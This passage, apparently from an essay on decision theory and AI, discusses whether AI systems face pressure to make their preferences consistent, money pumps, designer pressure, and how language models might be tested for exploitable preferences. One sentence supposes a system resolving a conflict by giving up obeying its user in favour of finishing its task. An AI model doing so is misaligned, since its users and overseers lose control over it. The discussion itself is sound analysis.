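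Grace admits that nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Humans still make the choices Allais described after hundreds of thousands of years. This may not tell us much about AI, because computers have sometimes done quickly what took humans that long, and people may have benefited from some inconsistencies, such as hypocrisy.

AI Impacts lists conditions for an agent to correct its inconsistent preferences. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be spread across many preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to be worth its attention. The agent must also be able and willing to change its preferences, rather than treating the loss as the sum of several improvements. AI Impacts allows that the pressure to make such corrections may often be too weak to matter.

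Evidence from people gives some support to this caution. Most of the students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed their answers, but only after someone pointed out the inconsistency. The two researchers thought that rough methods of pricing a bet might even be efficient, since they save effort and usually lead to reasonable results in a world not designed to exploit them. An AI system with plenty of computing power might check its preferences more easily than a person could, but it might also have many more to check.

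Even strong pressure towards consistency would not determine what the system ends up wanting. The student with the two bets, like Mr. S, could have made his preferences consistent in several ways, and he disliked the ones he considered. Grace answers that most changes will be small. A creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. This seems plausible, and people who had been through a money pump did mostly just lower their prices for long shots. But small changes can matter a lot when the original preferences conflict over something important. A system with conflicting preferences about obeying its user and finishing its task could become consistent by giving up either one.

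Designers have other reasons to change a system. Suppose a designer would pay at most $13 for a red ball, but her AI buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI's preferences may be consistent, since it can treat a ball on Tuesday as a different outcome from a ball on another day. She will still want to change them, because they differ from her own. Pressure from designers therefore favours systems that share the designers' preferences, and these systems will be only as consistent as the designers are.

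Finally, an agent may protect itself without changing its preferences. It could refuse offers from strangers, as Loomes and colleagues think people do, or keep to a plan it made at the start. If it has preferential gaps, it can follow Thornley's rule about options it has turned down. An agent that refuses to trade will miss some good offers, and refusing does not help Omohundro's traveller, who loses fuel without trading with anyone. But if a rule prevents most of an agent's losses, the agent has much less incentive to look for their cause.

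### Testing language models

Experiments can help show whether existing AI systems have exploitable preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave language models many pairs of described outcomes and made them choose one from each. They fitted a utility function to the answers and reported that larger models' choices had fewer cycles and fit such a function better.

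This study recorded the models' stated choices, and the models did not make trades or lose anything. Forcing a model to pick one of two outcomes also leaves no way to record a preferential gap, so its answers may look more complete than its preferences are.

A further reason for caution is that Lichtenstein and Slovic's students could have ranked the bets consistently in choices, and consistently by price, and still been open to a money pump, because the two rankings differed. Testing a language model for the same weakness would require asking it both to choose between options and to price them, then offering it trades based on its answers. To test Omohundro's prediction, the trades would also have to take away something the model could otherwise use for its task, and the model would need a chance to change how it responds.
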